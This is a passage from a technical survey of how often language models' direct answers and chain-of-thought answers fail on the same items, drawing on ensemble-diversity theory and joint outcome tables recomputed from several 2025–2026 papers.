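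A reasoned answer and a direct one are both wrong on 10.7% of items, while two reasoned answers are both wrong on only 9.9%, even though the mixed pair's error correlation is about half as large (0.29 against 0.57). As with the resampled answers in the previous section, the reason is the gap in accuracy. Direct answers are wrong on 35.5% of items and reasoned answers on 15.7%, so if errors were independent, a mixed pair would fail together on 5.6% of items and two reasoned answers on 2.5%. The covariance adds 5.1 points to the first figure and the variance adds 7.5 points to the second, but that difference is too small to close the initial gap.

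When a reasoned answer is wrong, a second reasoned answer is right 37% of the time and a direct answer 32% of the time, so a second reasoned answer is the better one to pair with the first. Multi-step items account for most of the difference. Reasoning rarely fails on them, but when it does, a second reasoned answer is nearly always right and a direct answer is nearly always wrong.

However, a small change in the mix of items would reverse this ranking. If three percent of all items were harmed by reasoning instead of being multi-step, one reasoned and one direct answer would both be wrong on 10.8% of items, and two reasoned answers on 11.4%. So the example doesn't show that a second chain of thought is generally better than a direct answer.

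Littlewood and colleagues describe the same trade-off between accuracy and correlation in software. Programs from a second method may mostly fail in different places from the first method's, yet be so unreliable that two programs from the first method make a better pair. They add that two mediocre but very different methods can also beat any pair built from the best two methods.

The mixed pair's joint failure rate is never higher than the average for the two same-mode pairs. The difference is ½E[(θ_A − θ_B)²], which can't be negative. In the example, the average is 19.3%, which is high because two direct answers fail together on 28.7% of items. The guarantee is therefore useful mainly to someone who doesn't know which mode is better.

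### What diversity is worth when answers are numbers

Researchers who study ensembles, or sets of models whose outputs are combined, call differences between the members diversity. Its value is easiest to state when the outputs are numbers and the combined answer is their average. Krogh and Vedelsby proved the basic result, the ambiguity decomposition, in 1994. For predictions *q*₁ to *q*ₘ with average *q̄*, and a true value *y*,

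(*q̄* − *y*)² = average of (*qᵢ* − *y*)² − average of (*qᵢ* − *q̄*)²

To prove this, we write each error *qᵢ* − *y* as (*qᵢ* − *q̄*) + (*q̄* − *y*), square it and average over the members. The cross term vanishes because deviations from an average sum to zero.

Suppose the true value is 10 and two predictions are 8 and 14. Their squared errors are 4 and 16, which average 10. Averaging the predictions gives 11, which has a squared error of 1. The difference of 9 is the ambiguity, the second term on the right. It is 9 because each prediction is 3 away from 11, and 3 squared is 9. The ambiguity can be calculated without knowing the true value, and increasing it reduces the combined error if the average individual error stays the same.

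The decomposition does not guarantee that the combined prediction will improve on the best member. If the correct answer is 10 and the members predict 10 and 14, the combined prediction of 12 has a squared error of 4, which is lower than the members' average squared error of 8 but higher than the first member's error of 0.

Wood, Mu and colleagues (2023), in *A Unified Theory of Diversity in Ensemble Learning*, went further and asked what happens on average when the members themselves vary at random, for example because of different training data. They proved that

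expected loss = noise + average bias + average variance − diversity

Noise is the error that no model could avoid. For squared error, a member's bias is the squared distance between its average prediction and the best possible prediction, and its variance is how much its predictions scatter around their average. Diversity is the expected ambiguity. The result holds for squared error, cross-entropy (a standard measure of error for predicted probabilities) and several other losses, provided that the predictions are combined in a way that suits the loss. Squared error requires the ordinary average, and cross-entropy requires a rescaled geometric mean.

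Since diversity is only one of the terms, Wood and colleagues argue that researchers shouldn't try to maximise it. In one of their experiments on recognising handwritten digits, ensembles of small neural networks were more diverse than ensembles of larger ones but less accurate, because the larger networks had much less bias and variance. In the four-type example, too, a weaker but more different partner lost to a stronger one.

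The theory also distinguishes resampling one mode from adding a second. The randomness could also come from sampling answers to a numerical question. Repeated answers from one mode scatter around the same centre, so averaging them reduces variance but not bias. Two modes can have different centres, and Wood and colleagues call the spread between those centres disparity. Disparity makes the ensemble's bias lower than the average bias of its members.

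Adding a second mode of answering helps most when the two modes err in opposite directions. Suppose the true value is 10, reasoned answers centre on 12, and direct answers centre on 9. Their squared biases are 4 and 1, but their average centres on 10.5, with a squared bias of 0.25. Averaging more reasoned answers could not achieve this, because the result would still centre on 12. If the direct answers centred on 11 instead, the average would centre on 11.5, with a squared bias of 2.25, and the direct answers alone would do better.

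### Why right-or-wrong answers are different

Most tests in this field score answers as right or wrong, which statisticians call 0/1 loss. Wood and colleagues proved that for 0/1 loss, the difference between the average error of an ensemble's members and the error of the ensemble itself always depends on the correct answer, whatever rule combines the votes. How much disagreement helps therefore cannot be calculated from the disagreement alone.

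The amount of disagreement among votes doesn't determine whether majority voting helps. Suppose two of three votes on a yes/no question are yes and one is no. If the correct answer is yes, taking the majority lowers the error rate from the individual average of one-third to zero. If the correct answer is no, it raises the error rate from two-thirds to one. The votes are the same in both cases, so any measure of their disagreement is too.

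Researchers often call diversity "good" when the dissenting votes are wrong and the majority overrules them, and "bad" when the majority overrules dissenting votes that are right. In *When does Diversity Help Generalization in Classification Ensembles?*, Bian and Chen (2019) derived a diversity term for yes/no votes that reflects this distinction. It equals the members' average error minus the ensemble's error, so it can be positive only when the vote is right and negative only when the vote is wrong. They also found that increasing diversity reduced an ensemble's error effectively only within certain ranges.

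A majority vote can't settle a disagreement between one direct answer and one reasoned answer. Picking one at random when they disagree gives an expected accuracy equal to the average of the two modes' accuracies. In the four-type example, that average is 74.4%, well below the 84.3% from always using the reasoned answer. The disagreement is useful only with further information about which answer to trust.

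### How many independent votes a set of answers is worth

Sampling many answers and taking a vote runs into the same problem of shared difficulty. Suppose a model gives *K* answers to each item, all with error rate μ, and every pair of answers has error correlation ρ. The share of wrong votes on a randomly chosen item then has variance

μ(1 − μ) × (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ) / *K*

With *n* independent votes the variance would be μ(1 − μ)/*n*. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of votes:

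*n* = *K* / (1 + (*K* − 1)ρ)

As *K* grows, the number of independent votes the samples are worth approaches a ceiling of 1/ρ. Extra samples average out the randomness of individual draws but not the difficulty of the item, which is the same for every sample. With the ρ of 0.57 for reasoned answers in the four-type example, even infinitely many chains would count as fewer than two independent votes.

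*Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured this on small open-weight models that answered GSM8K questions with sampled chains of thought. For the 7-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, ρ was about 0.59, and 32 chains were equivalent to 1.67 independent votes, up from 1.55 with eight. Across three models from different families, 32 chains were equivalent to between 1.7 and 2.1 independent votes.

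The formula assumes that every answer has the same error rate and every pair has the same correlation. Repeated samples from one mode meet these assumptions, but a mixture of direct and reasoned answers generally does not. The formula also matches only the variance of the vote share, not the probability that the majority is wrong, so two groups of answers with the same μ and ρ can have different majority-vote accuracies if their difficulty functions have different shapes.

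The beta-binomial model fills this gap by assuming a shape. It supposes that θ varies across items according to a beta distribution, a flexible family of curves between 0 and 1 with two parameters, α and β. Given an item's θ, the answers to it are independent. The two parameters are fixed by

μ = α / (α + β) and ρ = 1 / (α + β + 1)

The statistical model then gives the probability of any number of wrong votes out of *K*. For the Qwen model, both parameters are below 1, which makes the distribution U-shaped. On most items, Qwen is nearly always right or nearly always wrong, so voting can't change much.

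Yu and colleagues compared this beta-binomial model with one that assumes independent votes. For Qwen with 32 chains, the independent model predicts a majority-vote accuracy of 100.0%, but the actual accuracy was 81.9%. For a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model that was usually wrong, it predicts 20.6%, but the actual accuracy was 42.4%, so here the correlation kept voting from lowering accuracy. The beta-binomial predictions were within 1.5 points for all three models, partly because the researchers had fitted the beta-binomial model to the same data. When they fitted it to four chains on half the questions and predicted the result of 32 chains on the other half, it was off by 3.3 to 4.8 points, compared with 18 to 24 points for the independent model.

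Majority voting raises the error rate on items where θ is above one-half and all wrong votes count together. Eckhardt and Lee considered inputs on which 60% of programs fail. A single program is wrong 60% of the time on these inputs, a majority of three is wrong 64.8% of the time, and larger groups are wrong more often still. In the four-type example, voting among many reasoned answers would entrench errors on the missing-fact and harmed items. When there are more than two possible answers, wrong votes may split. Yu and colleagues calculate that if half of all chains are right and the rest scatter evenly over three wrong options, the right answer gets 75% of the votes cast for either it or any one wrong option.

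They also tried to reduce the correlation by giving each of eight chains a differently structured prompt. Across five models and 12 benchmarks, this lowered ρ in 55 of 60 cases, by 16% on average. But majority-vote accuracy changed little, and sometimes fell. So in real models, as in the four-type example, making answers less correlated doesn't by itself make them more useful. In one case the different prompts increased the correlation by 90%. A half-billion-parameter model that was guessing on a two-option test chose option B in 77% of its answers under the new prompts, so its errors fell on the same questions.

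### What shared weights imply

Repeated answers from one mode can't have negatively correlated errors on average, because the amount by which their joint failure rate exceeds the rate expected under independence equals the variance in failure probability across questions. This constraint doesn't apply between direct and reasoned answers, even though they come from the same weights. The model processes different text before answering in each mode, so its chance of failing a given question can differ greatly between them. A model could in principle be reliable in each mode exactly where it is unreliable in the other.

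Two separately sampled answers are independent once the item, the prompt and the weights are fixed, and the difficulty functions already include the effect of the shared weights. The answers stop being independent if one becomes part of the input to the other. For example, if a model gives its direct answer first and then reasons in the same conversation, the chain of thought can build on or justify that answer, and the probability that both are wrong is no longer θ_A(x)θ_B(x).

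Shared weights do matter when answers from one model are compared with answers from different models. Suppose half the models in a large pool have learned a fact and always answer a question about it correctly, while the other half always get it wrong. Two answers from one randomly chosen model are both wrong half the time, compared with a quarter of the time for answers from two randomly chosen models. The difference is the variance of θ across models on that question, so it adds to any correlation that arises because some questions are harder for every model.

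For one direct and one reasoned answer, the corresponding quantity is a covariance across models. It is positive if models that do well on a question in one mode also tend to do well in the other. A fact that some models lack would make it positive, since a model without that fact will usually fail in both modes. The covariance could be negative on a question where reasoning helps some models and misleads others.

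## What item-by-item comparisons show

Few papers publish a joint outcome table for the two modes, and most of those that do study other questions, such as when a model can skip its reasoning to save computing time. Six papers from 2025 and 2026 give enough figures to fill in 23 tables with more than 100 items each. At least 20 of these tables are for open-weight models with 32 billion parameters or fewer. The φ values and expected joint failures below were calculated from the published figures.

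The two modes generally fail together more often than they would if their errors were independent, but far from always. In 21 of the tables, φ is between 0.17 and 0.64, and when the reasoned answer is wrong, the direct answer is also wrong 52% to 95% of the time. The other two tables give a φ of about zero, but they conflict with other figures in the same paper.

In 21 of the 23 tables, more answers change from wrong to right with reasoning than from right to wrong. This is just another way of saying that reasoned answers are usually more accurate, because *b* − *c* is the difference between the two accuracies.

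### Exam questions

Lewis-Lim, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Can Confidence Estimates Decide When Chain-of-Thought Is Necessary for LLMs?*, tested three models on seven sets of questions, including common sense, general knowledge, arithmetic, graduate-level science and law-school entrance tests. To get direct answers, they told the model to output only the final answer and ended the prompt with a cue such as "Answer:". For comparison, they used an oracle that turns on reasoning exactly when the direct answer is wrong.

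That oracle's accuracy is 1 − *d*, and the rest of the table follows from the accuracy of each mode. For Qwen3-32B, direct answers were right 67.8% of the time, reasoned answers 83.8% and the oracle 87.9%. Both modes therefore failed on 12.1% of items. Only the direct answer was right on 87.9 − 83.8 = 4.1%, and only the reasoned answer on 87.9 − 67.8 = 20.1%. (For Qwen3-8B, the paper prints an oracle gain of 4.0 points over reasoned answers, but its accuracies give 4.7.)

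*Thinking in a Crowd* (Zhao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) gives all four shares for two hybrid models on 6,828 school science questions from the ScienceQA collection. The paper mainly studies how misleading background information affects reasoning, but these shares are for the questions without that information added.

| Model and questions | Both right | Only reasoned right | Only direct right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ | Highest possible φ |
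|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B, seven sets | 49.0% | 30.9% | 5.1% | 15.0% | 9.2% | 0.29 | 0.54 |
| Qwen3-32B, seven sets | 63.7% | 20.1% | 4.1% | 12.1% | 5.2% | 0.40 | 0.64 |
| Qwen3-8B, seven sets | 53.1% | 26.0% | 4.7% | 16.2% | 8.8% | 0.37 | 0.60 |
| Qwen3-8B, ScienceQA | 85.3% | 10.9% | 1.1% | 2.7% | 0.5% | 0.34 | 0.50 |
| Hunyuan-7B, ScienceQA | 62.6% | 20.5% | 7.5% | 9.5% | 5.1% | 0.26 | 0.69 |

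On ScienceQA, the two models have fairly similar φ values, but the last column shows that Qwen's is 68% of its maximum and Hunyuan's only 37%. When Qwen's reasoned answer was wrong, its direct answer was also wrong 72% of the time, compared with 56% for Hunyuan. So Hunyuan's two modes fail on different questions more often than Qwen's. The raw φ values understate this difference because Qwen's two accuracies are far apart relative to its low error rates.

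Some of the items that only the direct answer gets right are probably lucky guesses. In the seven-set data, direct answers were right on 22% to 25% of the items that the reasoned answers got wrong, and blind guessing among four options would get 25% right. The comparison is rough because the question sets don't all have four options (some have two or five, and the arithmetic questions have none). Still, guessing alone could account for the four or five points that the oracle gains over reasoned answers.

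The seven-set values also pool different kinds of question, which can push φ either way. Lewis-Lim and colleagues report that on the arithmetic set, GSM8K, direct answers did very badly while chain-of-thought did well. This adds errors that occur only in the direct answers, which lowers φ. On the graduate-level science questions, both modes probably fail often, which would raise it. Determining which effect is larger would require a joint outcome table for each set.

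The ScienceQA values of 0.34 and 0.26 may be too high because Zhao and colleagues used each model's thinking switch to get direct answers. Lei and colleagues found that this method often leaves some reasoning in replies to multiple-choice questions.

### Puzzles and a commercial model

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025), which tests whether familiar puzzles mislead models, provides the closest thing to item-level evidence on a leading commercial model. Human graders marked the answers that ChatGPT and two other models gave to 149 puzzles, both with and without thinking.

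| Model | Both right | Only thinking right | Only non-thinking right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 41 | 48 | 3 | 57 | 42.3 | 0.44 | 0.53 |
| Second model | 54 | 33 | 18 | 44 | 32.0 | 0.33 | 0.82 |
| Third model | 44 | 37 | 25 | 43 | 36.5 | 0.18 | 0.85 |

ChatGPT's non-thinking answers were wrong on 57 of the 60 puzzles that thinking missed, nearly the maximum overlap the two error rates allow, so they were almost useless as a backup. The third model's non-thinking answers were right on 25 of the 68 puzzles that thinking missed, and the paper describes this model as having the greatest "complementarity" between modes. With only 149 puzzles, though, the 95% interval for its φ of 0.18 is roughly 0.02 to 0.33, so its errors in the two modes could be nearly independent or about as correlated as the second model's.

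It is also unclear how far the ChatGPT result applies to one model in two modes, because a commercial service can use different models for its fast and thinking options. And ChatGPT has changed a great deal since 2025.

### Judging which response is better

Developers often use a language model as a judge, which reads two responses to a prompt and picks the better one. Because only two verdicts are possible, any two wrong verdicts on the same pair of responses are identical.

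Jayarao, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Explicit Reasoning Makes Better Judges*, tested small Qwen3 models on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs in which one response is labeled "better". They used the same prompt with thinking on and off, and showed each pair in both orders. Their joint outcomes for Qwen3-4B cover four categories, including Chat Hard, which contains pairs with subtle differences, and Reasoning, which contains mathematics and code.

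| Category | Both right | Only reasoned right | Only direct right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ | Highest possible φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.4% | 2.7% | 1.8% | 2.1% | 0.2% | 0.46 | 0.90 |
| Chat Hard | 56.3% | 22.5% | 4.0% | 17.3% | 8.4% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| Safety | 81.5% | 6.2% | 2.7% | 9.6% | 1.9% | 0.64 | 0.87 |
| Reasoning | 79.9% | 16.6% | 1.7% | 1.9% | 0.7% | 0.17 | 0.41 |

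When the reasoned judge was wrong, the direct verdict was right 46% of the time in Chat and 48% in Reasoning, about as often as a coin flip would be. In Chat Hard and Safety, it was right only 19% and 22% of the time, which is worse than a coin flip. Something about those pairs leads both modes to the same wrong response.

Two rows need caution. RewardBench has only 358 Chat pairs, so the 2.1% of joint failures there comes to about 15 judgements. In the Reasoning row, the shares add up to a direct accuracy of 81.6%, but the paper's main results give 77.1%. In the other three categories, the two figures agree to within 0.2 points.

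The order of the responses helps explain why Reasoning has such a low φ. Without thinking, the judge changed its verdict on 23.6% of the Reasoning pairs when the two responses swapped places. One of the two verdicts must then be wrong, so these pairs account for 11.8 points of the direct error rate, or more than half of it. With thinking on, only 3.6% of verdicts changed. The direct judge was therefore making a kind of error that the reasoned judge largely avoided. In Safety, where φ is highest, changed verdicts account for only about a third of the direct errors. (Some changes may come from random sampling and not from the order.)

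### A reward model with conflicting tables

The second study of judging, *Fast-Slow Thinking RM* (Wu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), describes a reward model, which is a judge whose verdicts developers use to train other models. It is built on Qwen3-8B and has two modes. In fast mode, it gives its verdict as a single token, A or B. In slow mode, the word "tie" at the end of the prompt makes it write a chain of thought before giving its verdict.

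The researchers trained the fast mode on labelled pairs, then trained the slow mode by reinforcement learning, rewarding correct verdicts. Both modes use the same final weights. The fast verdict is one token, so it cannot contain any reasoning, which makes this one of the cleanest comparisons available.

The published joint outcome table covers three benchmarks, and two of its rows look very different from the other results. On RewardBench, both modes were wrong on 67 of 5,970 judgements, when independent errors would give 58. On JudgeBench, a harder benchmark where one response is objectively correct, both were wrong on 68 of 700, against an expected 69. Taken at face value, these rows mean the two modes' errors were practically independent (φ = 0.02 and −0.01). On RM-Bench, the third benchmark, φ was 0.42.

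However, the paper's analysis of when to switch modes also reports how many fast-mode errors slow mode could correct. The number for RM-Bench is 952 in both places, but the number for RewardBench is 436 instead of 671, and for JudgeBench it is 135 instead of 180. Combining the lower numbers with each mode's accuracy gives different joint outcomes. On RewardBench, for example, fast mode made about 746 errors, so if slow mode corrected 436 of them, both modes were wrong on about 310.

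| Benchmark and source of figures | Only slow right | Only fast right | Both wrong | Both wrong if independent | φ | Oracle accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RM-Bench, both sources | 952 | 331 | 623 | 189 | 0.42 | 92.2% |
| RewardBench, joint outcome table | 671 | 402 | 67 | 58 | 0.02 | 98.9% |
| RewardBench, switching analysis | 436 | 171 | 310 | 60 | 0.46 | 94.8% |
| JudgeBench, joint outcome table | 180 | 127 | 68 | 69 | −0.01 | 90.3% |
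| JudgeBench, switching analysis | 135 | 84 | 109 | 67 | 0.28 | 84.4% |

The lower numbers are more believable. They add up to 1,523 across the three benchmarks, which is the total given in the paper's text. In the switching analysis, fast mode made 68 high-confidence errors on RewardBench, and slow mode was also wrong on 50 of those. If there were only 67 joint failures, slow mode would have failed on 17 of the remaining 670 fast errors, or 2.5%. Its error rate on RewardBench as a whole is about 8%, so it would have to be unusually good at the items that fast mode was unsure about and got wrong.

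A simple mistake in matching verdicts could have produced the published rows for RewardBench and JudgeBench. If someone paired the fast and slow verdicts while the two lists were in different orders, each mode's accuracy would stay the same but the correlation between their errors would disappear. This is only a guess, but the joint failures in both rows are very close to what this mistake would produce.

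Wu, Zhang and colleagues conclude from the joint outcome table that better switching between the modes is the main remaining opportunity, because the oracle is so much more accurate than the model. On the corrected RewardBench figures, the oracle beats slow mode by about three points instead of seven, so there is less accuracy to gain from choosing between the modes.

### Why the two RewardBench studies seemed to disagree

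Before this correction, φ was between 0.17 and 0.64 in one study of RewardBench and 0.02 in the other. Pooling the four categories from Jayarao and colleagues, weighted by the number of pairs in each, gives a φ of 0.41, compared with the revised value of 0.46 for the reward model. The correction therefore removes most of the disagreement, although other differences between the studies could still have a small effect.

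The first is training. The reward model learned its two modes in separate stages from different signals, while Qwen3-4B came with both. Separate training could lead the modes to make different kinds of mistakes, and the published 0.02 would be good evidence for this if it were right. The RM-Bench value of 0.42, which doesn't depend on the disputed figures, suggests that the two modes still share many mistakes after separate training.

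The order of the responses could also affect φ. The 5,970 judgements are exactly twice the number of pairs in RewardBench, so the second study probably also showed each pair in both orders. If both modes favour the first response, they will fail on the same presentations and φ will rise. If only one mode has this bias, as seems mostly true of Qwen3-4B in Reasoning, φ will fall. Training on labelled pairs may have weakened the bias in the reward model's fast mode, but the paper doesn't report how often that mode's verdicts changed with the order.

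Wrong labels can also raise φ, but the two studies use the same labels, so this can't explain much of a difference between them. Wu, Zhang and colleagues also mention that in RewardBench's mathematics pairs, the better response often puts the final result in a box and the worse one doesn't. A judge that has learned to prefer boxed results can choose correctly in either mode without checking the mathematics, and it would tend to fail in both modes on pairs without that cue.

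Three of these studies tested Qwen3-8B or a model built on it. Its φ was 0.37 on the seven mixed sets, 0.34 on ScienceQA and 0.42 on RM-Bench. These values are surprisingly close, given how different the tasks and the ways of getting a direct answer were. Two of the three studies left little or no room for reasoning in the direct answers, so the positive correlation can't just be a result of models reasoning when they were supposed to answer directly.

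### Mathematics with and without a thinking block

The remaining eight tables come from Wu, Xu and colleagues, who tested four R1 models (smaller models trained on the output of DeepSeek-R1). To get a "no-thinking" answer, they filled in the thinking block with a statement that the thinking was finished, and the model then wrote its solution. In the paper's worked example, the model still solves the problem step by step in that solution, so these tables compare long reasoning with short reasoning, and φ should be higher than it would be for direct answers.

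| Model and test | Both right | Only thinking right | Only no-thinking right | Both wrong | Both wrong with the same answer | Both wrong if independent | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| R1-1.5B, GSM8K | 950 | 129 | 78 | 162 | 73 | 53 | 0.52 |
| R1-7B, GSM8K | 1,069 | 89 | 56 | 105 | 51 | 24 | 0.53 |
| R1-14B, GSM8K | 1,136 | 51 | 53 | 79 | 46 | 13 | 0.56 |
| R1-32B, GSM8K | 1,192 | 32 | 31 | 64 | 42 | 7 | 0.64 |
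| R1-1.5B, MATH-500 | 363 | 28 | 32 | 77 | 21 | 23 | 0.64 |
| R1-7B, MATH-500 | 361 | 77 | 9 | 53 | 18 | 16 | 0.51 |
| R1-14B, MATH-500 | 359 | 82 | 11 | 48 | 18 | 15 | 0.46 |
| R1-32B, MATH-500 | 369 | 62 | 22 | 47 | 26 | 15 | 0.45 |

These values are mostly higher than those for the other tasks. Reasoning corrected more errors than it introduced in all but two cases, both on these tasks: GSM8K with the 14-billion-parameter model and MATH-500 with the smallest model. In both cases, chain-of-thought and direct answers were almost equally accurate.

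φ rises with model size on GSM8K and falls on MATH-500, but this doesn't mean much. On MATH-500, the accuracy gap between the modes is wider for the three larger models, which lowers the highest possible φ. As a share of that maximum, φ is 0.66, 0.80, 0.75 and 0.59 from the smallest model to the largest, with no steady trend.

The wrong answers show a clearer trend. When both modes failed on a GSM8K question, they gave the same wrong answer 45% of the time for the smallest model and 66% for the largest. On MATH-500 the share rose from 27% to 55%. This agreement increased even though both modes fail together less often in larger models. One possible reason is that random slips disappear first as models improve, leaving errors on questions with a wrong answer key or misleading wording. These are four models from one family, so it is too early to say whether the trend continues in much stronger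 ones.

The counts reported by Wu, Xu and colleagues don't support the word "reliably" in their claim that each mode "reliably compensates for the other's failures" at every difficulty level. R1-7B missed 62 MATH-500 questions with thinking, and its no-thinking answers were right on nine of them. That number varies between runs, and other figures in the paper suggest an average of about 17 over eight repeats, still a minority of the missed questions. Across the four models on AIME24, a set of 30 competition problems, the no-thinking answer was right and the thinking answer wrong in three of 120 cases.

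### Compared with asking the same way twice

Of the six papers, only the one by Wu, Xu and colleagues includes a within-mode baseline, for R1-7B. They repeated each same-mode and mixed pairing eight times. They don't give complete tables for these pairs, but they report how many questions both answers got right, which is enough to estimate φ when combined with each mode's accuracy.

On GSM8K, thinking answers were 87.8% accurate, so two independent thinking answers would both be right on 77.1% of questions. In fact, both were right on 83.5% of questions on average. Dividing the difference, 0.064, by 0.878 × 0.122 gives a within-mode φ of about 0.60. The same calculation gives the other values.

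| Test | φ, two thinking answers | φ, one of each | Both wrong, two thinking answers | Both wrong, one of each |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 0.60 | 0.44 | 7.9% | 6.8% |
| MATH-500 | 0.73 | 0.41 | 9.5% | 9.0% |

Changing modes therefore seems to reduce error correlation more than resampling does. The mixed pair also failed together slightly less often, even though no-thinking answers were 13 points less accurate on MATH-500. Here the lower correlation seems to make up for the accuracy gap, which it did not do in the invented example with four kinds of item.

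These estimates are sensitive to small errors in the published accuracies, which seem to come from a single run for GSM8K and MATH-500, while the pairs come from eight. If thinking were one point more accurate on GSM8K than published, the within-mode φ would fall from 0.60 to 0.46 and the cross-mode φ from 0.44 to 0.38. The within-mode φ would still be higher, but the two kinds of pair would fail together almost equally often (5.9% and 5.8%). With the same change on MATH-500, two thinking answers would fail together less often than a mixed pair.

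Direct counts of matching wrong answers don't depend on those accuracies. Two thinking answers gave the same wrong answer on 4.9% of GSM8K questions and 5.2% of MATH-500 questions, compared with 4.1% and 3.7% for the mixed pairs. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* (2026) reports a consistent result for its "collision" rate, apparently the chance that two wrong answers from the same model match. On MATH-500, this rate was above 0.45 with reasoning and below 0.45 without it in all eight cases tested.

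The within-mode values and the formula from the previous section also give a lower limit on the correlation between the two modes' difficulty functions. Nobody has published the no-thinking value for R1-7B, but it can't be more than 1, so the correlation must be at least 0.44/√0.60 = 0.57 on GSM8K and 0.41/√0.73 = 0.48 on MATH-500. If repeated no-thinking answers were as consistent as repeated thinking ones, the correlations would be about 0.74 and 0.56. Questions that are hard for this model with a thinking block tend to be hard without one, but a fair number could still be much harder in one mode than in the other.

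## Why some errors are shared and others are not

A model gets many of the same questions wrong whether it answers directly or reasons first, but each method also fails on some questions that the other gets right. Whether an error is shared depends mostly on its cause. The cause of a particular error is hard to identify, and some of the best-known experiments on this are weaker evidence than they seem.

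### Facts that are missing or hard to recall

If a model never learned who won a minor chess tournament in 1931, reasoning can't supply the name. Missing facts like this produced most of the cross-mode correlation in the four-type example. Learning the wrong name is worse, because both modes will then tend to give the same wrong answer.

A model that fails to give a fact may still have encoded it. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026) separates facts that a model has not encoded from those it has encoded but does not recall when asked directly. Across 13 models and a set of facts from Wikipedia, thinking recovered 40–65% of the encoded facts that direct answers had missed, and both modes missed the rest. The gains were largest for obscure facts and for questions that reverse the usual direction, such as asking who a woman's son is instead of who his mother is. Failed recall therefore often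 causes errors that only direct answers make.

The same paper reports that frontier models encode nearly all the facts it tests. If that is right, a growing share of their factual errors should come from failed recall, and errors in chain-of-thought and direct answers should overlap less on factual questions than they do in small models. This may not hold for facts too obscure for Wikipedia.

One wrong answer can't show whether a fact is missing or just hard to recall, but repeated sampling can help. *Thinking to Recall* (2026) switched reasoning on and off in Gemini 2.5 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Qwen3-32B on factual questions, and measured pass@k, the probability that at least one of *k* sampled answers is right. If each sample for an item fails with probability θ, pass@k is 1 − θ*ᵏ*. For an item with θ = 0.9, ten samples include a right answer 65% of the time, but for an item where the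 model lacks the fact and can't guess it, they never do. A joint outcome table built from one sample per mode would usually record both items as direct errors.

### The same misleading cue

Both modes can also misread a question in the same way. Results on trick questions, which seem like a natural test of this, are mixed. *Thinking Fast and Slow in Large Language Models* (2022) used puzzles with a tempting wrong answer and found that reasoning helped models avoid it, though ChatGPT models still solved most of the puzzles when the prompt asked for the shortest possible answer. In *BrainBench* (2026), extended thinking helped on questions that depend on social context but hurt on some physics questions and tricks of wording, where the model's first answer was sometimes right. Neither result shows how often both modes misread a trick question in the same way.

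Pictures allow a better test because researchers can control which cues they contain. *Seeing Right, Writing Wrong* (Zhang, 2026) asked vision-language models, which are language models that also accept images, which of two overlapping shapes was in front. The overlap gives the answer, but a model may instead assume that the lower shape is closer, as is often true in photographs. The 1,600 questions covered 400 scenes in which a shape's height did not predict the right answer.

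Zhang forced direct answers by supplying the opening "Answer: (" and taking the option letter to which the model assigned the higher probability. For reasoned answers, the model first wrote up to 512 tokens of reasoning. Zhang then estimated by how many percentage points a lower position raised the probability that the model would place a shape in front. The last column is calculated from the published counts.

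| Model | Effect of lower position on direct answers | Effect on reasoned answers | Direct answers right | Reasoned answers right | φ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3.5-8B | +87.1 | +60.2 | 55.6% | 60.1% | 0.69 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | +91.6 | +44.2 | 53.4% | 56.9% | 0.43 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-3B | +92.4 | +43.5 | 52.4% | 53.0% | 0.42 |
| InternVL3-8B | +69.2 | +16.1 | 63.7% | 68.4% | 0.30 |
| Phi-3.5-Vision | +22.2 | +3.6 | 59.5% | 57.3% | 0.30 |
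| Molmo-7B-D | +14.6 | +9.1 | 88.2% | 75.1% | 0.23 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | +26.0 | −16.2 | 78.9% | 77.3% | 0.13 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B-Thinking | +20.1 | −7.5 | 88.7% | 87.3% | 0.02 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | +5.0 | −12.2 | 96.3% | 90.3% | −0.01 |

The more both modes relied on height, the more their errors coincided. A model that always chose the lower shape in both modes would get the same half of the questions wrong in each, so φ would be 1. InternVL3.5-8B comes closest to this. In the three Qwen3-VL models, height biased direct answers one way and reasoned answers slightly the other way, so a picture that misled one mode was a little easier for the other. Their φ values are lower than any of the undisputed ones in the previous section. The covariance formula predicts this when different things make an item hard in each mode. The link between height and shared errors is still only a pattern across nine models,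 which also differ in other ways.

Zhang also tested six commercial or very large models on a harder set of about 570 questions. The published counts give a φ of 0.75 for Claude Opus 5.5, 0.80 for GPT-6 Astra and 0.80 for Gemini 4 Argon. When Claude's reasoned answer was wrong, its direct answer was also wrong in 68 of 88 cases. But these three models ran at their lowest reasoning setting, which may still allow some hidden reasoning, and that would make the two modes look more alike. With reasoning fully off, φ was 0.60 for Qwen3.8-Max, 0.47 for HY4 and 0.55 for DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. These values are higher than most in the table. The harder pictures don't seem to be the reason, because DeepSeek's φ was also about 0.61 on the original set.

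### Answers settled before the reasoning

Sometimes the model would give the same answer before reasoning as after it. Researchers call reasoning post hoc if the answer is already settled before it starts. *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Lanham, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports an early test for this. The team sampled 100 chains of thought per question from a 175-billion-parameter model on eight multiple-choice tasks. They cut each chain off before the first sentence and after every sentence, and asked for an answer each time.

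The chain of thought changed the answer less than 10% of the time on two sets of school science questions and one similar set, but more than 60% of the time on AQuA, a set of algebra problems. How often it changed the answer didn't track how much reasoning improved accuracy. On LogiQA, a logic test, cutting the chain short changed the answer more often than on any task except AQuA, yet reasoning raised accuracy only from 42% to 43%. Many changes must therefore have cancelled each other out or replaced one wrong answer with another.

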